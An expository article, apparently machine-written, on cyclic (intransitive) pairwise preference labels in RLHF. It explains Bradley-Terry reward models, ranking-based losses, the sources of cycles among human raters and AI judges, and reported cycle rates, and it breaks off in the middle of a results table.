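# Cycles in pairwise preference labels, and whether training on rankings removes them

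## Pairwise labels, rankings and reward scores

A pairwise label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater preferred. Companies that build large language models collect these labels from people and from other language models, and use them to train a model to give answers that raters like. Sometimes the labels form a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences that contain a cycle are called intransitive. Most training methods turn the labels into one score per response, and no set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because numbers always have an order. One proposed remedy is to have raters rank several responses at once and train on the ranking. It is unclear whether this solves the problem, since a ranking cannot record a cycle either.

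### From a rater's choice to a training signal

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. Finally, the language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point.

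To collect a label, a developer samples two or more responses to one prompt, preferably from the model in training or a closely related one, and shows them to a rater. Some raters only pick a winner. Others use a graded scale, such as five points from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, or the eight points of Anthropic's early work, which had no tie option. According to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces these ratings to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training.

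Some developers ask for absolute marks, say from 1 to 5, mostly as a supplement to comparisons. Comparisons dominate because they are often easier to collect and more reliable than marks. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) repeats this point from work on several widely used methods.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Once trained, it can score responses that no rater has seen, which it needs to do because the labels are sparse. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical dataset compares each response with just one other, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A cycle needs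 at least three responses, each compared with two others, so a dataset that compares each response only once can't show any cycles, even if its raters' preferences are intransitive.

### Three responses, eight patterns

Pairwise preferences form a graph in which each response is a dot and each preference is an arrow from the preferred response to the other one. Three responses make three pairs, and each arrow can point either way, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns if ties are ruled out. Six of them are rankings, one for each order of the three responses. The other two are cycles, A → B → C → A and its reverse. A rater who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, which is a useful baseline for judging any reported cycle rate.

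Four responses allow 64 patterns of pairwise labels, but only 24 of these are rankings. Mathematicians call a set of such arrows, one for each pair, a tournament. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) restates the known result that a tournament is a ranking if and only if it contains no three-way cycle. Any loop of four, A → B → C → D → A, contains a three-way cycle because of the arrow between A and C. If that arrow runs from C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it runs from A to C, then A, C and D do. Longer loops can be shortened in the same way, so it is enough to check triples.

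The statisticians Kendall and Smith called these three-way cycles circular triads and built a measure on them, the coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triads) / (largest number possible)

A ζ of 1 means a perfect ranking. Five responses contain ten triples, of which at most five can be cyclic, so one cyclic triple gives ζ = 0.8 and a cycle rate of 10 per cent of triples. In a very large set, at most about a quarter of the triples can be cyclic, so ζ = 0.8 means that about 5 per cent of them are. If the rate instead counts response sets with at least one cycle, the set of five counts as one such set, however many of its triples are cyclic. A cycle rate therefore means little unless its unit is given.

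### Transitivity in choices and in probabilities

Single choices are transitive if, whenever a rater prefers A to B and B to C, the rater also prefers A to C. But raters are sometimes inconsistent and differ from one another, so theorists also define transitivity in terms of p(A,B), the probability that a rater picks A over B.

Weak stochastic transitivity is the mildest common version of transitivity for pairwise preferences. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) defines it as the condition that if p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2, then p(A,C) is too, where p(A,B) is the probability that A is preferred to B. The condition fails if p(A,B) = 2/3, p(B,C) = 2/3 and p(A,C) = 1/3, because C then beats A two times in three. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives this example and shows that three equal groups of people can produce it, even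 though each group has a consistent ranking.

Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter than the weak condition. It requires p(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C). Si gives a counterexample from an experiment on snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61 per cent. All three figures exceed one half, so the weak condition holds and there is no cycle. The strong condition fails because it requires the last figure to be at least 84 per cent. *To stay discovered* (2018) gives an equivalent definition that makes the failure easier to see, in which a better item must do at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. M&M's beat Fruit Snacks but do worse against KitKat, winning 16 per cent of the time compared with 39 per cent for Fruit Snacks.

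Checking whether real raters' preferences are transitive takes many comparisons. Most statistical tests assume that transitivity holds and look for violations, but Toyoda points out that finding none is not evidence that it holds. Toyoda's own test declares preferences transitive only when the data rule out intransitivity, and its simulations use 100 to 900 comparisons of every pair. With one label per pair, the test can never declare preferences transitive, because its statistic stays below 1.4 and the threshold at the 5 per cent level is about 4.2.

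### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are connected. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result, since the probability depends only on the difference. Training minimises the loss −log P(chosen over rejected), averaged over the labels. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a label that contradicts the current scores changes the weights more than one that agrees with them.

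Two lines show why such scores can never produce a cycle:

1. P(A over B) is above 1/2 exactly when r_A > r_B.
2. A cycle would need r_A > r_B, r_B > r_C and r_C > r_A, and therefore r_A > r_A, which is impossible.

The argument requires only one number per response and a rule that the higher number wins, so it doesn't depend on the particular curve and also covers marks from 1 to 5. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that it also covers the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. To allow for cycles, they give each response a vector in addition to its score, so that the result can depend on which responses are being compared. The argument applies only to predicted preferences, since individual labels drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities can still form a cycle by chance.

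Bradley-Terry also requires much more than the absence of cycles. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.73 for each adjacent pair and 0.88 for the outer pair, which satisfies the strong condition. Every other choice of scores satisfies it too. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) places Bradley-Terry inside the class of strongly transitive models, which lies inside the class of weakly transitive ones. Under Bradley-Terry, any two of the three probabilities also determine the third. From the snack figures of 0.84 and 0.58, the formula predicts that KitKat beats Fruit Snacks 88 per cent of the time, but the observed figure was 61 per cent. A Bradley-Terry model can therefore fit badly even when there is no cycle.

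The formula assumes a single reward function for everyone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that this assumption breaks down when annotators have different preferences. In Sun and colleagues' interpretation of the formula, every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution. Under this interpretation, 0.73 is the share of annotators who would pick A. They also argue that the exact probabilities matter less than the order, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to pick out the good ones.

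### Rankings as labels, and the loss computed on them

A developer can ask a rater to order three or more responses from best to worst instead of choosing between two. (Lambert uses "ranking" for any relative judgement, including one between a single pair, but the narrower sense is what matters for cycles.) A ranking of three responses can express only six of the eight possible patterns of pairwise preference, because the other two are cycles. A rater whose pairwise choices would form a cycle has to break it somewhere to complete the ranking, and the finished ranking does not show where, or that there was a cycle.

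Raters can supply labels as pairs or as ranked lists. Developers can compute the loss, the quantity that training reduces, on pairs or on whole lists, regardless of which format the raters used. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, is the standard example of combining ranked labels with a pairwise loss. Lambert recounts that its raters ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and its developers then split each ranking into all the pairs it implies and applied the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The developers of Starling, an early pair of open models, used a loss based on Plackett-Luce, which treats each ranking as a whole.

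| What the rater supplies | What the loss compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One choice between two responses | Two scores | Standard Bradley-Terry reward model |
| A ranking of K responses | Two scores at a time, over K(K−1)/2 pairs | InstructGPT |
| A ranking of K responses | All K scores together | Starling |

There is no fourth row for single pairs with a listwise loss, because with K = 2 the Plackett-Luce loss is the Bradley-Terry loss.

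If a reward model trained as Starling's was beats one trained on separately labeled pairs, the gain could come from the raters' different task, the larger number of comparisons per prompt, or the different loss. To isolate the effect of the loss, an experimenter has to train on the same set of rankings twice, once split into pairs and once whole.

### Three tests of a coherent reward signal

Advocates of training on rankings hope it will produce a more coherent reward signal. "Coherent" can mean at least three things here: that the signal contains no cycles, that fresh labels would lead to the same order, or that the signal agrees with what raters prefer.

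A judge can give pairwise answers without cycles and still not produce a repeatable ranking, and the reverse is also possible. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that shuffles the candidates at random and then answers every pairwise question in line with the shuffle. Its answers never contain a cycle, but its rankings are unrelated from one run to the next. The paper also describes a method that always outputs the same final ranking while its pairwise answers are full of cycles.

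The gap also appears with real language models. Pokharel and colleagues had three of them compare households in need of housing and patients in emergency departments, two at a time, and turned the answers into rankings. They measured cycles by ζ and reproducibility by Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs that two rankings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by all pairs. Identical rankings have a τ of 1 and unrelated ones a τ near 0. Llama always had the best ζ, and Qwen the best τ. In data simulated from a Bradley-Terry model, the two measures rose together closely as the number of candidates grew, so simulation alone would have suggested that either could replace the other.

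A score can be consistent without agreeing with raters. One that simply counts the words in a response has no cycles and comes out the same every time, but it may have little to do with what anyone prefers. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way. The usual check of a reward model's agreement with raters is the share of held-out labels in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Cycles limit how high this share can be, because if most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any set of scores must contradict the majority on at least one of the three pairs.

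Counting cycles is informative for people and AI judges who compare responses directly, because their preferences can form cycles. A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot produce a cycle, even if its weights are random and it has never seen a label. The absence of cycles in a reward model trained on rankings is therefore no evidence for training on rankings, since a model trained on pairs has none either. A comparison between the two has to be based on how well their scores hold up under fresh labels and how often they match the raters.

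## How cycles arise in pairwise labels

Some cycles disappear when the same pairs are labeled again, and others recur, depending on the cause. Some are mistakes. Others come from a rater whose rule can choose between any two responses but can't consistently rank three, or who notices different things in different pairs. Raters who are each consistent can disagree with one another, so their combined labels can form a cycle. The order in which two responses appear can also sway the choice. Several of these causes can affect the same dataset.

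### Random error

Suppose that A is better than B and B is better than C, and that a rater labels each of the three pairs correctly with probability p, independently of the other two. Two of the eight possible patterns are cycles:

1. A over B, B over C, C over A. The rater gets two pairs right and the pair of A and C wrong, which has probability p × p × (1 − p).
2. B over A, C over B, A over C. The rater gets only the pair of A and C right, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p.

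Together they have probability p(1 − p) × (p + 1 − p) = p(1 − p).

A rater who guesses has p = 0.5, and 25 per cent of triples are then cyclic, the same rate as for coin tosses. The rate falls to 16 per cent at p = 0.8 and 9 per cent at p = 0.9. Some guessing is likely in practice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that annotators sometimes answer when they have no underlying preference.

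Developers can't observe p, because they don't know the true order. But they can measure how often two raters agree. If both raters have the same p and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

The expected cycle rate is therefore (1 − a)/2, where a is the agreement rate. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, uses the same relation between error and agreement for one person who answers a question twice. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the two answers match 82 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a cycle rate of 9 per cent. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, cite agreement between human annotators as low as 65.7 per cent on open-ended tasks. At that rate, error alone would produce cycles in about 17 per cent of triples.

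The shortcut assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Usually the best and the worst of three responses are easier to tell apart than two neighbours, and then it predicts too many cycles. Pokharel and colleagues give the general formula, in which q is the chance of a mistake on each pair:

P(cycle) = (1 − q_AB)(1 − q_BC) q_AC + q_AB q_BC (1 − q_AC)

Suppose a rater gets neighbouring pairs right 90 per cent of the time. If the responses are evenly spaced and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the rater has only a 1 in 82 chance of getting A and C wrong, and the cycle rate is 2.0 per cent. Average agreement over the three pairs would be 87 per cent, from which the shortcut predicts a cycle rate of 6.4 per cent, more than three times the correct figure.

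The shortcut can also predict too few cycles. Birnbaum describes a person with one fixed order who makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time on neighbouring pairs and 30 per cent of the time on the outer pair. This person produces cycles 25 per cent of the time, as often as someone who guesses, but the shortcut predicts 13 per cent.

When errors become less likely as candidates get further apart, nearly all cycles involve close neighbours. Pokharel and colleagues prove that with n evenly spaced candidates under Bradley-Terry, the expected number of cyclic triples grows in proportion to n. The total number of triples grows roughly as n³, so the cycle rate falls as 1/n². In their tests of three language models, however, the rate stayed about the same as the number of candidates grew, and they conclude that the models' errors do not follow this pattern. This is weak evidence because they varied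 the number of candidates by taking random subsets of a fixed group, and a random subset has the same expected cycle rate as the whole group regardless of how the errors arise.

Treating cycles as noise is a common simplification. The guarantees for AI judges' labels in *Voting with the Graph* (2025) assume that most cycles come from random error. The paper acknowledges that error rates vary with question difficulty, and that preferences can be genuinely intransitive when one response is more accurate and another more creative.

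### Several criteria in one rater

A rater can produce a cycle without making any mistakes. Suppose a rater cares mainly about accuracy but does not trust small differences in it. The rater picks the more accurate response if the two responses differ in accuracy by more than 5 points, and the more readable one otherwise.

| Response | Accuracy | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 9 |
| B | 84 | 6 |
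| C | 88 | 3 |

A and B differ by only 4 points in accuracy, as do B and C, so the rater chooses by readability and prefers A to B and B to C. A and C differ by 8 points, so the rater chooses by accuracy and prefers C to A, which completes the cycle.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. In his example, an employer hires the more intelligent of two applicants if their IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. The rule is attractive when the main criterion is noisy, because small differences in an unreliable score may mean nothing. Tversky also found that some students' choices between gambles formed the cycles that the rule predicts.

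Language models produce similar cycles. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, gave 20 models Tversky's gambles and some similar ones, and counted 222 cycles in the direction of the threshold rule and 108 in the opposite direction. This imbalance does not prove that the models follow the rule, and Song and colleagues make no claim about how the models choose. As Birnbaum notes, an imbalance doesn't rule out error either. In the calculation above with p = 0.9, one direction has a probability of 8.1 per cent and the other 0.9 per cent.

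The cycle appears because the rater switches criteria between pairs. Having two criteria is not enough. If the accuracies were 80, 82 and 84, readability would decide every pair and the order would be A, B, C. If they were 80, 87 and 94, accuracy would decide every pair and the order would be C, B, A. A rater who added the two numbers in the table would get totals of 89, 90 and 91, which can't form a cycle. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, gives this switching as a source of systematic intransitivity, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives the same explanation for cycles in preferences between model responses.

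A rater can also use the same criteria every time and still produce a cycle, by letting them vote. Here the rater ranks three responses on three criteria and prefers whichever response wins on more of them:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Readability | B | C | A |
| Completeness | C | A | B |

Pairwise labels can form a cycle when a labeler prefers whichever response wins on more criteria. Suppose A beats B on accuracy and completeness, B beats C on accuracy and readability, and C beats A on readability and completeness. The labeler then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This rule ignores how large each win is, so a tiny advantage on two criteria outweighs a huge one on the third. The experiment in *Transitivity in health utility measurement* used options designed to trigger this kind of cycle. Each option combined a risk of immediate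 death, extra years of life, and days with migraine per week.

Even a single criterion can lead to a cycle if the outcome is uncertain. In Birnbaum's example, three gambles each pay one of three equally likely prizes. X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. If the gambles are played separately, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Comparing average payouts would avoid the cycle.

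### Attention that shifts with the pair

Raters have limited time, and some differences are easier to spot than others. A false statement may be obvious next to a response that contradicts it, but easy to miss next to a response on a different aspect of the question. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of choosing one response divided by the probability of choosing the other:

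log-odds = default + attention × true difference in value

The true difference is the one a rater would see after considering everything relevant. Attention is a non-negative number that can vary from pair to pair. The default covers everything else that pushes the choice one way, such as format or the order of presentation. The formula is inspired by an economic theory in which people ration their mental effort, but Xing does not strictly derive it from that theory.

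In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for A over B are simply r_A − r_B. Going around a loop, they cancel:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

Xing proves the converse, that if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, some set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces them exactly. For independent labels, the sum around a loop equals the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a cycle to the chance of its reverse. Under Bradley-Terry this sum is zero, so the two directions of a cycle are equally likely.

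Uneven attention breaks this balance. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The table below uses one of the scales Xing considers. Its last column adds a default to the example, giving C a bonus of 1 in log-odds in every comparison, perhaps because C has attractive formatting.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Choice without a bonus | Choice with a bonus for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
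| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | A, 60% | A, 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | B, 88% | B, 73% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | A, 60% | C, 65% |

Without the bonus, the majority picks the better response in every pair, so there is no majority cycle. Uneven attention alone can never make the majority choose the worse response, because multiplying a difference by a positive number does not change its sign. But the log-odds around the loop sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 rather than zero, so no scores can reproduce them. If each pair gets one independent label, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A has a 21 per cent probability, and its reverse has a 3 per cent probability.

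With the bonus, the majority choices form a cycle. Raters clearly see C's weakness when they compare it with B, but they mostly notice C's formatting when they compare it with A. If their attention were the same for every pair, the bonus would simply add points to C's score without breaking transitivity, though the score would still be a worse guide to C's true value.

Under the model, raters may split evenly between two responses because the responses are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that few raters notice. Xing calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and shows that the choices alone can't distinguish them.

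The evidence that attention causes cycles in real labels is indirect. Xing found more cyclic structure in Chatbot Arena votes than sampling noise would explain, but notes that pooling votes from different people and prompts could also have caused it. Xing also reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference between the bars on people's choices varied sixfold from person to person. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about the same as one full step in the true difference. But people may look longer at an option because they already favour it, and judging angles is a different task from judging text.

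### Several raters

Majorities can form a cycle even when no individual does. Let three people rank the same three responses:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, as in the table of voting criteria, but with people in place of criteria. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) applies the example to RLHF and observes that Bradley-Terry would fit if developers used only one person's labels, but they would then have to discard everyone else's.

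Such majority cycles arise only when raters disagree in particular ways. If each of three raters is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three responses, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6 per cent) produce a cycle. The share approaches 8.8 per cent as the number of raters increases, and it also grows with the number of responses. Cycles are less common when raters mostly agree.

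Most preference datasets have too few labels per pair to establish a majority. If each of the three people in the table labels a different pair, three of the six possible assignments produce a cycle. If the raters come from three large groups of equal size, one for each ranking, and a randomly chosen person labels each pair, the chance of a cycle is one third. This is higher than the 25 per cent from random guessing, even though every rater has a consistent ranking. Two raters chosen at random from this pool would agree on a pair 56 per cent of the time, so the formula (1 − a)/2 predicts a cycle rate of only 22 per cent. The estimate is too low because the formula treats all disagreement as error around one shared order.

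Labels pooled from several people can form a cycle even when the majority preferences do not. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. If the first person compares A with B and B with C, and the second compares A with C, the dataset contains the cycle A > B > C > A. Assigning each pair to one of them at random produces a cycle a quarter of the time.

A single rater whose criteria or mood change over time can produce cycles, as a group can. Birnbaum shows that someone who holds each of the three rankings in the table a third of the time will choose A over B in two thirds of trials, and will choose B over C and C over A at the same rate. In Birnbaum's experiment, which ran over 30 sessions, 14 of 22 participants showed signs that their preferences had changed.

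In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest that the same thing happens inside language models, which learn from text by millions of people with conflicting values. They asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In one set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, a model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Across the tests, a single ordering with random noise could not account for the inconsistencies.

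Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that mixes several consistent orderings, and it often predicted the choices better than a single score per item. They did not test it against a threshold rule or other explanations based on several criteria. A mixture of orderings can't fully explain the choices, because in 8 of the 28 combinations of language model and task, the fit put essentially all its weight on one ordering even though those choices also violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than noise would explain.

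### Order and position effects

The simplest example of a cycle comes from a judge that always picks the response it sees first. If the prompts show A before B, B before C, and C before A, the labels form a cycle. Swapping the order within every pair reverses the cycle. If the order is random, the labels are coin tosses. A milder bias matters mainly for close pairs, where it is enough to change the choice.

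This effect is easier to detect than the others because a developer controls the order. Yu and colleagues have their AI judge compare each pair in both orders and record a tie if the choice changes. Song and colleagues average the choice probabilities from the two orders. Both methods remove a constant preference for one position, but neither makes the remaining preferences transitive.

### What happens when raters answer again

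Random errors average out when each pair is labelled several times. With p = 0.9, one label per pair gives cycles in 9 per cent of triples. Taking the majority of three independent labels reduces this to 2.7 per cent, and taking the majority of five reduces it to 0.8 per cent. The improvement is slower for close pairs, and if raters have no preference the rate stays at 25 per cent however many labels a developer collects. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) states that this kind of averaging requires every label to be a noisy sample of the same stable preference.

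When raters disagree, collecting more labels can make a cycle more likely. For the three equal groups described above, the chance of a cycle is 33 per cent with one label per pair and 42 per cent when the majority of three labels decides each pair. It approaches 100 per cent as labels accumulate, because the raters' majority preferences are themselves cyclic.

| Cause of the cycle | One rater answers again | Many raters label each pair |
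|---|---|---|
| Random error | The same cycle rarely returns | The cycle disappears |
| Threshold rule or voting criteria | The same cycle returns | The cycle remains if most raters use the same rule |
| Uneven attention alone | The same cycle may return by chance | The majority cycle disappears, but scores still cannot match the probabilities |
| Uneven attention and a strong default | The same cycle tends to return | The cycle remains |
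| Different rankings among raters | Each rater is consistent | The cycle remains if the majorities are cyclic |
| Preference for a position | The cycle returns in the same order and reverses when every pair is swapped | The effect cancels if both orders are equally common |

To separate these causes, a developer needs to know who gave each label, because average choice rates can hide cycles. Birnbaum gives the example of a person who has a cyclic preference a third of the time, the reverse cycle another third, and a consistent ranking the rest. The averages look transitive, although the person's preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

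To solve this, Birnbaum asks the same person about all three pairs twice in one short session, with other questions in between. He counts any change of answer within the session as an error and uses these changes to estimate the error rate for each pair. If that rate is 10 per cent, a person with a consistent ranking produces the same cycle twice only 0.7 per cent of the time. A person whose preferences are truly cyclic does so 53 per cent of the time.

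This test needs some adjustment for AI judges. Yu and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, where a language model usually gives the same answer to the same prompt, so its mistakes usually repeat too. Chawla and colleagues instead sampled answers repeatedly, using four wordings of each question and both orders of presentation. The violations remained when they analysed each wording and order separately, so neither differences in wording nor a preference for one position could fully explain them.

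## How often cycles occur, and how much is noise

Psychologists have studied cycles in people's choices for more than fifty years and still disagree about how many people really have cyclic preferences. Their experiments are useful here because preference datasets for language models seldom include one person's judgments on all three pairs of a triple. Researchers can have an AI judge compare every pair, so its cycles are much easier to count.

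### Tversky's gambles and the dispute over them

In his 1969 experiments, Tversky used five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble had a chance of winning 1/24 higher and a prize 25 cents smaller than the one before, so the last paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Under the threshold rule described earlier, a person takes the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better odds when comparing the first with the last, which completes a cycle.

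Tversky gave a preliminary test to a larger group and kept the eight students whose choices were most intransitive. In the main experiment, these students chose between each pair 20 times. Even so, not all eight showed cycles. Because the students were selected for intransitivity, the results can't be used to estimate how common people with cyclic preferences are.

Critics also doubt the cycles were real. Tversky argued that inconsistency alone cannot explain a failure of weak stochastic transitivity. If someone has one fixed order and gets each pair wrong less than half the time, most of their answers on every pair follow that order, so their majority choices can't form a cycle. But Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober point out in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) that such a failure does not imply intransitive preferences, because a person may switch between consistent rankings.

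A mixture of rankings does have a limit. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, so the probabilities must satisfy

p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

In Birnbaum's example of someone who switches evenly between three rankings, the sum is exactly 2. Three probabilities of 0.8 sum to 2.4, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies, and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne had similarly found that they did not have to reject transitivity for Tversky's data once they allowed each participant a different order.

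Birnbaum agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak but objects to judging it by choice frequencies alone, because these also depend on how often people make mistakes. For example, the person described earlier errs 10 per cent of the time on neighbouring pairs and 30 per cent on the outer pair. The three probabilities are therefore 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which sum to 2.1 and break the limit even though this person's ranking never changes.

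Other researchers think cycles are common. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way predicted by their model, which assumes that people compare gambles one dimension at a time. This evidence is open to the same objection as Tversky's, since mixtures of transitive preferences can also violate weak stochastic transitivity. *Risky decision making* (2016) raises that objection against several earlier claims of intransitivity.

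Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, have a stronger case. They designed lotteries around the paradox behind Birnbaum's three gambles. Cycles could be the most common pattern of choice among these lotteries, even after they considered whether transitive preferences plus noise could explain the choices.

How often cycles occur seems to depend as much on the options as on the people comparing them. Experimenters who look for cycles choose options that should produce them, whereas developers sample responses from a language model without that aim. Laboratory rates are therefore weak evidence of how often raters' preferences between model responses are cyclic.

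### Why human labels rarely show cycles

Most preference datasets have one pair per prompt, which rules out cycles. Datasets with more responses per prompt don't always reveal cycles either, because some developers derive the pairs from an existing order. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions, an average of more than four per question. Nearly all of them come from a Stanford dataset of comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Its compilers treated one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still had a higher vote score. The other two sources contain about 53,000 comparisons, at most 4 per cent of the total. Vote scores are numbers, so the labels derived from them can't form a cycle within a question, whatever the voters' preferences were.

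Asking raters for the best of several responses has the same effect. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people chose the best of four texts. Each choice implies three pairwise labels, all in favour of the winner, and leaves the other three pairs unlabelled.

MT-Bench, which has responses from six models to each prompt, is more promising. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used its human labels, which cover 1,814 of the 2,400 possible pairs (15 for each of 160 prompts). A researcher could count cycles in these data, but there are too few labels per pair to separate mistakes from stable preferences.

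Chawla and colleagues took 4,030 jokes from an earlier study in which five people rated each pair, and found that a chain of preferences led from every joke to every other, so the comparisons must contain cycles. But two people who disagree about a single pair already create a cycle of two, so this finding doesn't show how many triples are cyclic.

### What repeated judgments imply

There are no direct counts, so the best clue is how often people repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 51 pairs, or 68 per cent.

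By the formula (1 − a)/2, error alone would then produce cycles in 16 per cent of triples, with each label right 80 per cent of the time. Consistency also depended on the strength of the first preference:

| First answer | Same response favoured again | Cycle rate implied by error alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 13% of triples |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 21% of triples |
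| Both | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 16% of triples |

These are rough estimates. With 75 repeats, the margin of error on the 68 per cent is about 11 points, and it is wider if some of the ten people were more consistent than others. Some people may have switched to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice, and some may have changed their minds. The researchers also picked pairs whose responses differed substantially, so people might judge ordinary pairs less consistently.

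The 68 per cent is barely higher than the 65.7 per cent agreement between different annotators mentioned earlier. If both figures applied to the same task, most disagreement between raters would come from each rater's own inconsistency rather than from settled differences of opinion. This is only weak evidence, because the figures come from different tasks.

Agreement was also low in the early work at OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues wrote the instructions, yet they agreed with one another on the best of four texts only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They agreed with hired labelers 46 per cent of the time on summaries and 38 per cent on which text was the most positive. The formula for pairs does not apply to these choices among four.

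### Cycle rates of AI judges

Jahan and colleagues tested three AI judges on long answers, asking about each pair three times and taking the majority. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of a fixed baseline model. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used UltraFeedback, a dataset with several responses per prompt.

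| Study | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | "Testable" triples of answers | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4-Scout | Same | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5-flash | Same | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar, coherence | Four judges | All triples of summaries | 0.8–4.1% |
| | Same four judges | Documents with at least one cycle | 33–50% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions, with one triple of responses each | 4.0–8.5% |
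| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Same | 20.9–22.9% |
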